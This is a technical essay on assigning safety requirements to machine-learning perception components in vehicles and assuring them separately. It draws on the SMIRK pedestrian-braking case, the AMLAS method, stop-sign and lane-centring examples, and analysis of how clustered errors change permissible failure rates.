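# Assigning safety requirements to machine-learning components and assuring them separately: when it works and when it fails

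## What separate assurance claims, and why engineers want it

Cars, aircraft and medical devices increasingly contain components whose behaviour is learned from data instead of programmed by hand. A failure in such a component can injure people, so the manufacturer has to show that the risk is acceptable. One way to do this is *separate assurance*. Engineers work out what the whole system must do to be safe, make one component responsible for part of that, and then collect evidence about that component alone, under stated assumptions about everything around it. Safety engineers have long divided their work this way. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how designers start from the level of risk that society tolerates and often try to set targets for each subsystem and component. It is harder to say whether this division still works when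 the component is a trained model.

### One requirement, from the car to the detector

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system for a simulated car. It is a convenient example because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code and safety documents with *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and the software computes the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If confidence in the detection is still high enough after these checks, the car brakes.

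A *hazard* is a condition or event in the system that can lead to harm. Borg and colleagues identified two. In the missed-pedestrian hazard, the car fails to brake for a person in its path. People may die, although the driver can still brake. In ghost braking, the car brakes hard when it should not, perhaps for a traffic cone. This can also kill people, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

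A *system safety requirement* is a condition the whole system must meet to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely. SMIRK's requirement is that the car shall brake automatically if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" addresses missed pedestrians, and the "only if" addresses braking for pedestrians who aren't there.

No camera network can meet this requirement by itself, since it controls neither the radar nor the brakes. The engineers therefore gave a share of it to the *ML component*, a part of the system with defined inputs and outputs whose behaviour comes from training. In SMIRK this is the pedestrian recognition component, which comprises the two networks and the code around them. Its share, the *allocated requirement*, is to identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a time to collision below four seconds, and to reject false alarms from input that does not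 resemble the training data. Numerical targets make this testable. A *false negative* occurs when the component outputs "no pedestrian" although a person is present, and SMIRK's false negative rate must not exceed 7% within 50 metres. A *false positive* is a detection where there is no pedestrian.

All of this applies only inside the *operational design domain*, the conditions the system is designed for. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: single-lane country roads, clear daylight with the sun overhead, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. The component is also required to recognise only upright people. Its requirements don't cover someone who has fallen in the road, although the vehicle requirement contains no such exception.

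A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety case for SMIRK's recognition component alone draws on 34 documents and other artefacts, the number prescribed by AMLAS, a University of York method for building such cases.

The remaining terms describe how failures in different components can be related. Suppose that in a different car, either the radar or the camera alone can trigger the brakes. If each misses one pedestrian in a hundred, and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in ten thousand encounters. Failures are *dependent* when their joint probability differs from the product of their individual probabilities. If the two sensors miss exactly the same people, the joint rate is one in a hundred, and the second sensor doesn't reduce the number of missed pedestrians. In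 a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables several components, as when a blown fuse cuts the power to both sensors. In a *cascading failure*, one component's failure makes another fail, as when the neural network overruns its time on a shared processor and makes the radar tracker miss its deadline.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that no component shows on its own or has in its specification. Suppose hard braking tips the nose of the car down, so that the pedestrian drops out of the camera's view. The detection disappears, the brakes release, the nose comes up, the pedestrian reappears and the brakes engage again. The car lurches towards the pedestrian even though every component works as designed.

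### Why nobody can write "pedestrian" down

For an ordinary component, such as the code that computes a braking signal, an engineer can specify the output for each input, and a tester can check the code against that specification. SMIRK's detector takes an image of 752 by 480 pixels, and nobody can list all the pixel patterns that count as a person. Developers of such components replace the detailed specification with representative data (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). The National Academies describe the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples. Since nobody can collect every possible input, that specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between known examples will get a response between their labels.

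Defining a pedestrian in words does not specify what one looks like in pixels. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and notes that "person" might come closer to what the engineers meant. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. People can follow both definitions because they already know what a person looks like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that a more explicit definition in formal logic, based on leg, torso, arm and head, only moves the problem to the body parts, because nobody can fully define a leg in pixels either.

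In practice, the people who label the images and the instructions they follow determine what "pedestrian" means. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Annotators must separate pedestrians from riders, and a cyclist waiting at a traffic light could be either. Under a widely used rule, anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, but in some images the foot is hidden or blurred. A further rule can cover some of those images, but no finite set of rules covers every case, and a longer guide causes new errors because annotators cannot remember it all.

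These choices affect safety. When Schwirten and colleagues removed highly ambiguous images from the training data, their detector produced fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer real pedestrians, with the largest drop for people partly hidden from view. Annotators also disagree with their own earlier labels. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average repeated only 81% of their labels.

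SMIRK avoids the difficulty because its pedestrians are eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, and the simulator labels their pixels. Real streets have no such catalogue, so an allocated requirement such as "no more than 7% false negatives" has a definite meaning only relative to a particular set of labelled images. This is why the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that the dataset must count as part of the specification. An assessor therefore has to judge the images as well as the score. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also caution that high or low recall, the proportion of pedestrians that the model detects, does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation, because the consequences of a miss depend on the situation.

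### Why divide the work at all

Engineers have practical reasons to assure the parts separately rather than test only the finished car, even when a component is this hard to specify.

Different organisations often build different parts of a vehicle. A carmaker may buy its camera system from one supplier and its brakes from another. It can give each supplier a requirement to meet, but it can hardly make either one responsible for the whole vehicle. Even SMIRK, a research demonstrator, involved six organisations. A typical automated vehicle is far more fragmented. The reference architecture that the National Academies reproduce has eight separate computer vision components in the perception subsystem alone.

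Developers also want to reuse detectors that worked in earlier vehicles. In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, the developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Developers also need to retrain detectors, because vehicles and objects that were absent from the training data keep appearing on roads. The National Academies therefore consider it necessary to continually collect new cases and retrain systems that operate in open environments. If developers had to re-examine the safety argument for steering, brakes and radar with every new version of the detector, updates would be slow and expensive.

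Testing a component separately also makes it practical to run many more tests. SMIRK's developers generated 616 scenarios for each human figure, varying little more than speed, angle and distance, under a clear sky. Paterson and colleagues list 1,728 combinations of conditions under which a stop-sign detector should remain reliable, made up of four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of how much of the sign is hidden and three of damage to it. Testing SMIRK over a comparable range would take more than a million scenarios for each figure. A computer can run a detector over a million stored images, whereas driving a million encounters with a whole car is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous.

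A single integrated statistical model of an entire system, such as a vehicle, is usually not a feasible alternative either, according to *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), which proposes a way to estimate the reliability of ML components from field data. According to the paper, industrial safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

### The claim, and where it can break

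The claim behind separate assurance is that if the component meets its allocated requirement G, and the assumptions A about the rest of the system and its environment hold, then the system meets its safety requirement S. That is, A and G together imply S. Computer scientists call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning.

Evidence about the component supports only G. Someone else has to show that A is true of the actual car, and people who understand the whole vehicle have to argue separately that S follows from A and G. In SMIRK, A includes the assumption that the radar picks up every person on a collision course in time. If the radar misses someone, the software never sends an image to the detector, and the car does not brake, even though the detector has made no error and its measured false negative rate is unchanged. S also has to be read as a statement about probability. Taken literally,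 the vehicle requirement permits no misses, but the component requirement permits a false negative rate of 7%, so the argument can show at most that collisions stay acceptably rare.

The inference can fail in several ways:

- The hazard analysis overlooks a hazard, so that no component receives a requirement to control it.
- The allocated requirement uses a measure, such as average recall, that hides poor performance in the situations where a miss is most dangerous.
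- The test images differ from what the camera meets on the road.
- An assumption about the radar, the brakes or the driver is false, was never written down, or stops being true after an update.
- Two requirements on the same component conflict, as when a lower detection threshold saves pedestrians and causes ghost braking.
- A backup fails together with the component that it backs up.
- Several functions share one network, and retraining it for one of them degrades another.
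- The assembled car behaves in a way that no test of a single part could reveal.

### Two positions

Engineers disagree about how far to rely on the claim. Some argue that safety is a property of whole systems and can't be certified in parts. In their view, a detector by itself is neither safe nor dangerous, because harm requires a speed, a road, a braking distance and a person. Accidents can also arise from interactions between parts that all work as specified, and engineers use system-theoretic hazard analysis to look for these interactions. Research on testing gives this view some support. Earlier research had found that testing the model alone leaves many safety violations undetected, so Borg and colleagues tested their detector in a simulated car that brakes.

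The opposing school holds that engineers can assure a component once they have scoped it within its system. AMLAS is the leading method of this kind. Its central claim is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment, and it explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has identified those requirements correctly. Paterson and colleagues, who present the method, call safety assurance "a system-level issue" and say that AMLAS must be combined with guidance covering the wider system. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error, likewise takes AMLAS to imply that safety arguments are meaningful only when grounded in the broader system.

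Both schools accept that a component cannot be called safe without reference to its context. They differ over whether engineers can describe that context completely enough before anyone relies on the component. Paterson and colleagues concede that a complete description is particularly hard to achieve in open environments. They report that deployment of a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that had not been identified at the design stage. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. This discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

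The requirements seem to have been incomplete when the system went into use, and a critic of component assurance can add that no figure for classification accuracy would have exposed the gap. A defender can reply that the method worked, since AMLAS is iterative and provides for monitoring in use. Testing the whole system beforehand might not have found the hazard either.

There is still little evidence that engineers can put separately assured parts back together. SMIRK is an independent application of AMLAS, but it covers only a simulated road with a single pedestrian in perfect weather. Herd and colleagues define assumptions and guarantees for each component but leave combining several components to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists moving from component evidence to defensible claims about the system as one of the field's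 open challenges.

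## From a hazard to a requirement on the learned component

Evidence about a component is only as useful as the requirement it supports, so engineers have to get the requirement right before they train or test a model. The York method AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) sets out a procedure for this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presented the original version, and Paterson and colleagues later applied it to a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car.

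### The six stages

AMLAS starts where the hazard analysis of the whole system ends. Engineers can do that analysis with SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a companion method with eight stages, which Shahbeigi and Hawkins summarise. They first describe the system's operating context, then identify hazardous scenarios, and then define a safe operating concept, which includes the system safety requirements. In the fourth stage they divide these requirements among subsystems and components, one level of the design at a time. At each level they must explain why the smaller requirements preserve the intent of the larger one, and a table linking parent to child is not enough. The last four stages deal with the design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. SACE leaves the inside of each component to other methods, such as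 AMLAS for learned components.

| AMLAS stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Allocated requirements; descriptions of the system and environment | Measurable requirements on the model; results of validating them |
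| 3. Data | Model requirements | Data requirements; separate sets of development, internal test and verification data |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development and internal test data | Trained model; log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Trained model; model requirements; verification data that the developers have not used | Verification results |
| 6. Deployment | Trained model; descriptions of the system and environment | Results of testing the model on its target hardware and in the system |

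Each stage ends with a written argument, and the six arguments together form the component's safety case. If a test fails in stage 5, the engineers may have to go back to the data or to the requirement itself.

In stage 1, the engineers decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet. They need to know from the hazard analysis how a wrong output leads to harm. For example, the detector reports no sign, the planner keeps its speed, and the car enters a junction in front of crossing traffic. They also need to know what the rest of the system does, because other parts may already control some of the risk. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without machine learning can reduce the burden on the learned component. A person who checks its output may do the same. In a cancer-screening system, the requirement on the component depends on how closely an independent clinician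 examines each result. The engineers then have to allow for automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine too readily.

One stage 1 requirement in the guidance is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Stage 1 requirements don't mention neural networks or metrics. In stage 2, the engineers translate them into requirements that a tester can measure on a model. For example, "in their correct position" becomes a requirement that no box the network draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Stage 2 always yields both *performance* requirements, which set a score that the model must reach, and *robustness* requirements, which list the variations in lighting, weather or posture under which it must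 still perform.

Engineers then validate the model requirements by expert review or by simulating a system whose component meets them. The simulation is most informative if the component makes as many errors as the requirement permits, since a better component would make a weak requirement look adequate.

### Assumption A1.1

In AMLAS, the component's safety case relies on assumption A1.1, that the system safety process has identified the allocated requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues assign the argument and evidence for this assumption to the safety case of the overall system.

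This is a reasonable division of labour, because the people who train the network seldom know the braking distances or the accident statistics. But a component's safety case can then be complete and correct even though the requirement is wrong. SMIRK's requirements, for instance, leave out people lying in the road, so a perfect score in its tests would not protect them. An assessor who receives only the component's case can't detect such a gap. They have to ask for the system document that supports A1.1 and check that it describes the same camera, brakes and speed limit as the component's case.

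Engineers also have to revisit A1.1 as they learn more about the model. Hawkins and colleagues require a safety analysis of the model's outputs, with any new failure modes reported to the system engineers. They point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph. A hazard analysis that lists only "misread speed sign" would not distinguish between these errors.

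Sometimes defining an unsafe output is the hard part. Paterson and colleagues describe the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, machine-learning developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe and how the model's recommendations could contribute to them.

### A worked example: stop signs

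Paterson and colleagues begin with the requirement that the vehicle obey all traffic signs and narrow it to stop signs. The vehicle must recognise a stop sign early enough to halt safely. From this they derive three requirements on the detector, SR1 to SR3. They name the facts behind each number but give no calculation, so the arithmetic below uses illustrative values.

SR1 requires the detector to correctly detect any stop sign on the vehicle's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

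The 80-metre figure depends on the car's speed and deceleration. A car travelling at speed v and decelerating at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 70 km/h and a comfortable 3 m/s², that is 63 metres, which leaves 17 metres to spare, or 0.87 seconds of travel. If a slippery road limits the deceleration to 2.4 m/s², the car needs 79 metres and must brake almost as soon as the sign comes into range. At 80 km/h, it needs 82 metres even at 3 m/s², so 80 metres is too short.

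The 95% depends on the frame rate and on the decision component, the software that decides when to accept the detector's output. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and dividing it by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance. For example, if the car may miss one stop sign in 10,000 miles and passes 1,000 stop signs in that distance, the acceptable probability of missing any one sign is 1 in 1,000.

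At ten frames per second, the camera delivers eight frames in the 0.87 seconds before the car must brake. Suppose the decision component accepts a sign after five detections in those eight frames. If the detector finds the sign in exactly 95% of frames, the car misses 1 sign in 2,700, which is within the target. With the same detector but a decision component that requires six detections, the car misses 1 sign in 170, almost six times the permitted rate. These figures assume that errors in successive frames are independent, but real errors often persist from frame to frame, which makes the miss rate higher.

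SR2 requires that the probability of identifying a stop sign on the planned route where none exists shall be less than 1% in each frame. A car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, or provoke another driver into overtaking suddenly. At ten frames per second, the 1% limit permits a false stop sign about every ten seconds on average, which is acceptable only if the decision component ignores isolated detections. If another team later changed that component to brake at the first detection, the car would become dangerous even though the detector still met SR2.

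SR3 requires the detector to place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. This limit depends on road layout. Beside a motorway exit, for example, a sign may apply only to vehicles leaving the motorway. If the detector misplaces the sign, the car may stop abruptly on the main carriageway. Engineers therefore need to know how roads and signs are arranged across the operational design domain, and a limit that works at one country's junctions may be too loose at another's.

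### From the detector to the model

In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues replace SR1 to SR3 with a single requirement, MLR1, that the *mean average precision* for stop signs shall be no less than 0.90. This measure combines the share of signs the network finds, the share of its detections that are correct, and how well its boxes fit. The fit is the *intersection over union*, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Because MLR1 is a single average, good results on one of the original requirements can hide a violation of another.

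It is also doubtful whether MLR1 secures SR3, because the model's boxes are measured in pixels and SR3 is in metres. To justify the threshold, Paterson and colleagues propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that a box whose overlap violates MLR1 also violates SR3. But safety requires the converse, that every box violating SR3 also violates MLR1.

A stop sign 75 centimetres wide, seen from 80 metres by a camera like SMIRK's, is about eight pixels wide in the image. If the car estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by roughly ten metres. The predicted and true boxes still have an intersection over union of almost 0.8, and SMIRK's developers count anything from 0.5 upwards as correct. The network could therefore score well on MLR1 while the distance error is about eight times the 1.2 metres allowed by SR3. A map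 or a laser scanner could supply the distance instead, but then SR3 is a requirement on the whole perception system, and the detector cannot meet it alone.

MLR2 requires the same score of 0.90 across the ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage listed earlier. Experts set these ranges by judging what the car will meet, and the safety case has to include a justification that the list is sufficient. For fog, Paterson and colleagues show an illustrative curve in which the score drops below 0.90 when the simulated fog exceeds a level of 0.5. The curve supports MLR2 only if fog on real roads stays below that level, so someone has to relate the simulated scale to real visibility.

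### What happened in SMIRK

Borg and colleagues believe that SMIRK was the first comprehensive application of AMLAS by people other than its authors. They took most of their numbers from earlier work. The four-second time-to-collision threshold came from a previous braking system, and they checked it against braking distances at different speeds. They took an accuracy target of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted most of the other requirements from a published detector for pedestrian crossings. They then tested in the simulator whether the targets were workable. Unlike the stop-sign example, their rationale does not start from a tolerable number of collisions.

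Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and found that two robustness requirements were missing: the component must recognise pedestrians regardless of their size, and regardless of their appearance.

However, the inspection seems to have left a gap in the distances that the numerical targets cover. Most of the targets apply within 80 metres. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so 80 metres is enough for a pedestrian who stands still. But the operational design domain also includes people who move at almost 15 km/h. If someone runs towards the car at that speed, the time to collision falls below four seconds at about 94 metres. Between 80 and 94 metres, the component must identify that pedestrian, but no target specifies how reliably. Beyond 80 metres, it missed children in 24% of the images. Borg and colleagues treat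 those distances as outside the domain and don't count the misses against the requirements.

An independent team tested the component on 208,884 images of figures and objects that the developers had not used. The table compares the detection network alone with the network plus SMIRK's anomaly detector, which checks for unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
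| Accuracy of at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% false negatives within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in 99% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 99.87% | 97.7% |

The network alone produced too many false positives. The anomaly detector solved this but also rejected real pedestrians, raising the number of misses about eighteenfold. The last row sets the requirement at 99% of sequences, but Borg and colleagues allowed 3% of sequences to fail when they judged the results. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% failed, which meets the looser limit but not the written requirement. They still conclude that the component met all its requirements.

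In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the complete car always began to brake at the first possible frame, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car struck them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car had slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second when it hit them. Neither collision violated the vehicle requirement, because under it the car has to perform emergency braking but does not have to stop in time.

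Borg and colleagues found it hard to explain what their measurements meant, even within their own team. A predicted box that overlaps the true box by less than half counts as a false positive, even if it contains part of a real pedestrian. After the anomaly detector had removed all the non-human objects, most of the remaining false positives were badly fitting boxes around distant children. Braking for these children would have been correct, so the errors had nothing to do with ghost braking, the hazard that the false positive limit was supposed to control. Borg and colleagues advise organisations to train their staff in what the metrics mean.

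It was also difficult to test whether the component rejects unfamiliar objects. A simulated road contains only the objects that developers put there, so the tests used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids instead of the varied objects found on a real roadside. At close range, the anomaly detector could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person, and the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

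SMIRK's developers had little guidance for writing their requirements. In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that neither SACE nor AMLAS explains in detail how to define and structure clear ML safety requirements, how to assess them, or how to show that they trace back to the system. Their criticism is more credible because Hawkins is AMLAS's lead author. Paterson and colleagues also list how to define precise metrics as an open question.

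As a partial remedy, Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest *satisfaction arguments*, which record why a set of lower-level requirements is enough to meet a higher one. For SR1, such an argument would state the speed, deceleration, frame rate and decision rule used to calculate the 95%. An engineer who changed the decision rule could then see that the 95% needed recalculating.

### Requirements to keep at system level

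Some safety requirements should never be allocated to the learned component, but others can be. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and Donnell, 2023) applies AMLAS to a network that detects wildfires in satellite images. The network can miss a fire, report one that does not exist, or put a fire in the wrong place. All three errors depend on how the network interprets an image, so engineers can reasonably allocate the requirements that limit them to the network.

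The time between the outbreak of a fire and the alert depends on how often a satellite passes over the region, and therefore on the size of the constellation. If the next pass is three hours away, even a perfect network cannot raise the alarm for three hours. So the requirement for a timely alert has to apply to the whole system, and engineers can assign only part of it to the learned component, such as a maximum processing time per image. The AMLAS guidance notes that real-time targets also depend on the hardware, so engineers can test them only on the integrated component.

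By the same thought experiment, if the system could violate a requirement even if the component made no errors, the component should not be assigned that requirement in its present form. "The car shall not hit pedestrians" would fail this test in SMIRK, because the car hit two people it had detected immediately. SR3 also fails if the camera has too few pixels to determine the distance to the sign.

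A requirement is also suspect if it mentions something the component cannot observe. SR1 and SR2 refer to the vehicle's planned path, but the detector receives only camera images, and a separate planner computes the path. A cleaner division would require the detector to find every stop sign in view and the planner to decide which signs apply.

Engineers should also hesitate to assign a requirement to the learned component when a simpler part could meet it. SMIRK's rule for rejecting pedestrians detected in mid-air is a few lines of ordinary code, which a tester can check far more easily than a network's behaviour on unusual images.

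Finally, a requirement is not ready for allocation if it leaves the developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the requirement is "detect stop signs as reliably as a careful driver", someone still has to determine how many signs a careful driver misses, and whether that number is tolerable for a whole fleet of cars. AMLAS treats acceptable risk targets as an input from domain experts or regulators. If the target is missing, the people who train the network will choose it when they set the detection threshold.

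## Turning an hourly failure rate into a threshold for the model

Suppose two stop-sign detectors each find the sign in 95% of frames, as SR1 requires. The first misses frames at random. The second finds nineteen signs out of twenty in every frame and never finds the twentieth, perhaps because stickers cover part of it. As in the earlier example, the car gets eight frames before it has to brake, and it accepts a sign after five detections. The car overlooks about 1 sign in 2,700 with the first detector and 1 in 20 with the second.

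A detector with the same 95% score can be worse than one with a complete blind spot. If it misses four of the eight frames for one sign in ten, the car overlooks one sign in ten, because it needs five detections to recognize a sign.

A test that only counts frames can't distinguish these detectors. Engineers therefore have to make an assumption about how the model's errors cluster in time before they can turn a tolerable number of failures per hour into a threshold for its developers.

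### The lane-centring case

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces a safety target from a whole car down to a neural network that detects lane markings. The car is 1.8 metres wide and keeps itself in the centre of a 3.7-metre motorway lane at 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). The network finds the markings in each camera image, a lane tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers. When the markings disappear, the tracker extrapolates from earlier detections.

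| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | A probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour that the lateral error stays above 0.66 m for longer than 143 frames in a row; no extrapolation beyond 0.94 s |
| Learned component | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |

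Accuracy here is the share of frames that the network classifies correctly, and precision is the share of its detections that are real markings. Shahbeigi and colleagues allocate a little under half of the vehicle's failure budget to perception, based on published failure rates of components in autonomous vehicles. Since 94 frames correspond to 0.94 seconds, the camera must deliver 100 frames per second. A run of 143 frames then lasts 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

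Shahbeigi and colleagues require that the model's probability of failure throughout 143 frames stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They don't show how this follows from the perception requirement of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. An hour contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If the network could fail in each with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 320 times the perception budget. The two figures agree only if the network could cause harm in about eight stretches per hour. Every conversion from hours to events needs such a count, so an assessor should ask where it comes from.

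### What a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ permits

The permitted probability of the network failing in a single frame, p, must keep the probability of 143 failures in a row below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Of the four values of p below, only 0.027 comes from Shahbeigi and colleagues. The other three are recalculated from the same limit.

| Assumption about successive frames | Permitted p |
|---|---|
| Each frame fails independently | 0.86 |
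| Failure becomes 5% more likely with each failed frame, up to certainty | 0.24 |
| The same growth, as published | 0.027 |
| A failure, once begun, lasts for the whole run | 0.0000000006 |

If frames fail independently with probability p, the probability that all 143 frames in the run fail is p¹⁴³, and p can be as high as 0.86 without exceeding the limit. A network that was wrong in six frames out of seven would meet the limit, but nobody would accept it. The case study still appears to assume independence in one place. It limits the share of frames without a detection to 0.798, exactly the value at which the probability that 94 independent frames all lack a detection is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

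For accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume instead that errors reinforce each other. Using an exponential growth model with a factor of 1.05, they report that p must be below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. They don't give the formula, but one reconstruction reproduces the number. In it, the network fails in the first frame with probability p, in the next with probability 1.05p, then 1.05²p, and so on. The product of all 143 terms is p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³, which equals 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ when p is 0.027.

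In this reconstruction, the conditional probability passes its maximum of 1 after about 75 frames and reaches 27 in the last one. Capping it at 1 raises the permitted p to about 0.24. So if the published figure was derived this way, the error made the requirement stricter than necessary under the growth model.

A threshold of 0.027 is strict, but it gives no protection against errors that persist. If every failure lasts for the whole run, p itself has to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The permitted error rate changes by a factor of more than a billion between the top and bottom rows of the table, although the safety target stays the same.

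Shahbeigi and colleagues treat persistent failures differently. They write that a blind spot or a gap in the training data can make the network fail with certainty until someone fixes it, so developers must eliminate such failures instead of assigning them a probability. If engineers find any reproducible failure during validation, they have to repeat the safety process. This rule is sensible, but it makes the car's safety depend on how thoroughly the developers searched for failures, which an accuracy score does not measure.

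The final accuracy threshold of 0.889 also allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the calculated limit of 2.7%. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the calculated value against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" and chose 0.889 as a practical lower bound. They don't say how much the mitigations contribute or what the validation found, so a reader can't check this step. With the growing probability capped at 1, an error rate of 11.1% would satisfy the limit at 5% growth per frame but not at 13%. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume the growth factor of 1.05 and don't measure it in the case study.

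The recall and precision thresholds come from the stricter figure of 0.027 and the limit of 0.798. Their effect depends on how many frames contain markings. On a motorway where markings are visible in every frame, a network with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 makes an error in about 9% of frames, which again exceeds 0.027.

Another requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected positions to 0.66 m, to match the permitted lateral error. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m.

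The case study is still useful. It is one of very few that print the whole chain of numbers from vehicle to model, and readers can find the weak steps only because it does.

### How long a miss lasts

A growth factor is hard to measure, but the average length of a miss is easier. Engineers can use it in a simple model with two states, "detected" and "missed", and a fixed probability of switching from each state to the other at each frame. To describe a detector this way, they need both the share of frames it misses and the average length of a miss in frames.

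Applied to the lane-centring limit, the model gives the following values, again by recalculation.

| Average length of a miss | Permitted share of missed frames |
|---|---|
| 8 frames (0.08 s) | 10% |
| 10 frames (0.10 s) | 0.19% |
| 20 frames (0.20 s) | 0.00009% |

A small increase in the average length of a miss uses up the whole margin. Cutting the network's error rate from 11.1% to 2.7% would raise the permissible average only from 8.0 to 8.6 frames. Under this model, developers should reduce long misses before trying to raise the overall score if they want a safer car.

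Simulations support this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) replaced the perception software of a simulated self-driving car with a two-state model, then varied the detection rate and the length of the longest gap in detection. The car had to follow another vehicle to a red light. Collisions became less frequent as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the longest gap had a much greater effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

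Scattered errors can still be harmful. In another scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road, and the simulated software detected the person in every frame but sometimes lost the track and treated the person as a new object. As the probability of losing the track approached one half, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict the crossing and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues invented the error patterns rather than measuring them on a real detector, so their results show what the planning software can tolerate, but not how often real detectors exceed that tolerance.

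### Linking frames to crashes

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) makes the assumption about clustering an explicit part of the safety case. It treats the acceptable probability of a crash as a risk budget and divides it among dangerous scenarios, reserving part of it for scenarios the hazard analysis missed. Each scenario has a *linking expression*, a formula that converts the error rate per frame into the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors.

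The right formula depends on what causes the errors. When rain makes a detector misjudge the position of an oncoming car, Salay and colleagues treat the errors in different frames as independent. But if the cause is the way the car's surface reflects light, the error recurs in every frame, and a formula that assumes independence would badly underestimate the risk.

In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A detector processes ten laser scans per second, and a tracker keeps each object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five further misses interrupt the braking for long enough to cause a crash. A dangerous approach therefore contains at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 scans.

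On the public KITTI driving dataset, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. After adding a margin for sampling error, Salay and colleagues use miss rates of 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in an approach is then 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Crowded scenes account for about 4% of frames but almost nine-tenths of the estimated risk. Their estimate is high because it is based on only 67 frames, not because the detector performed worse in them.

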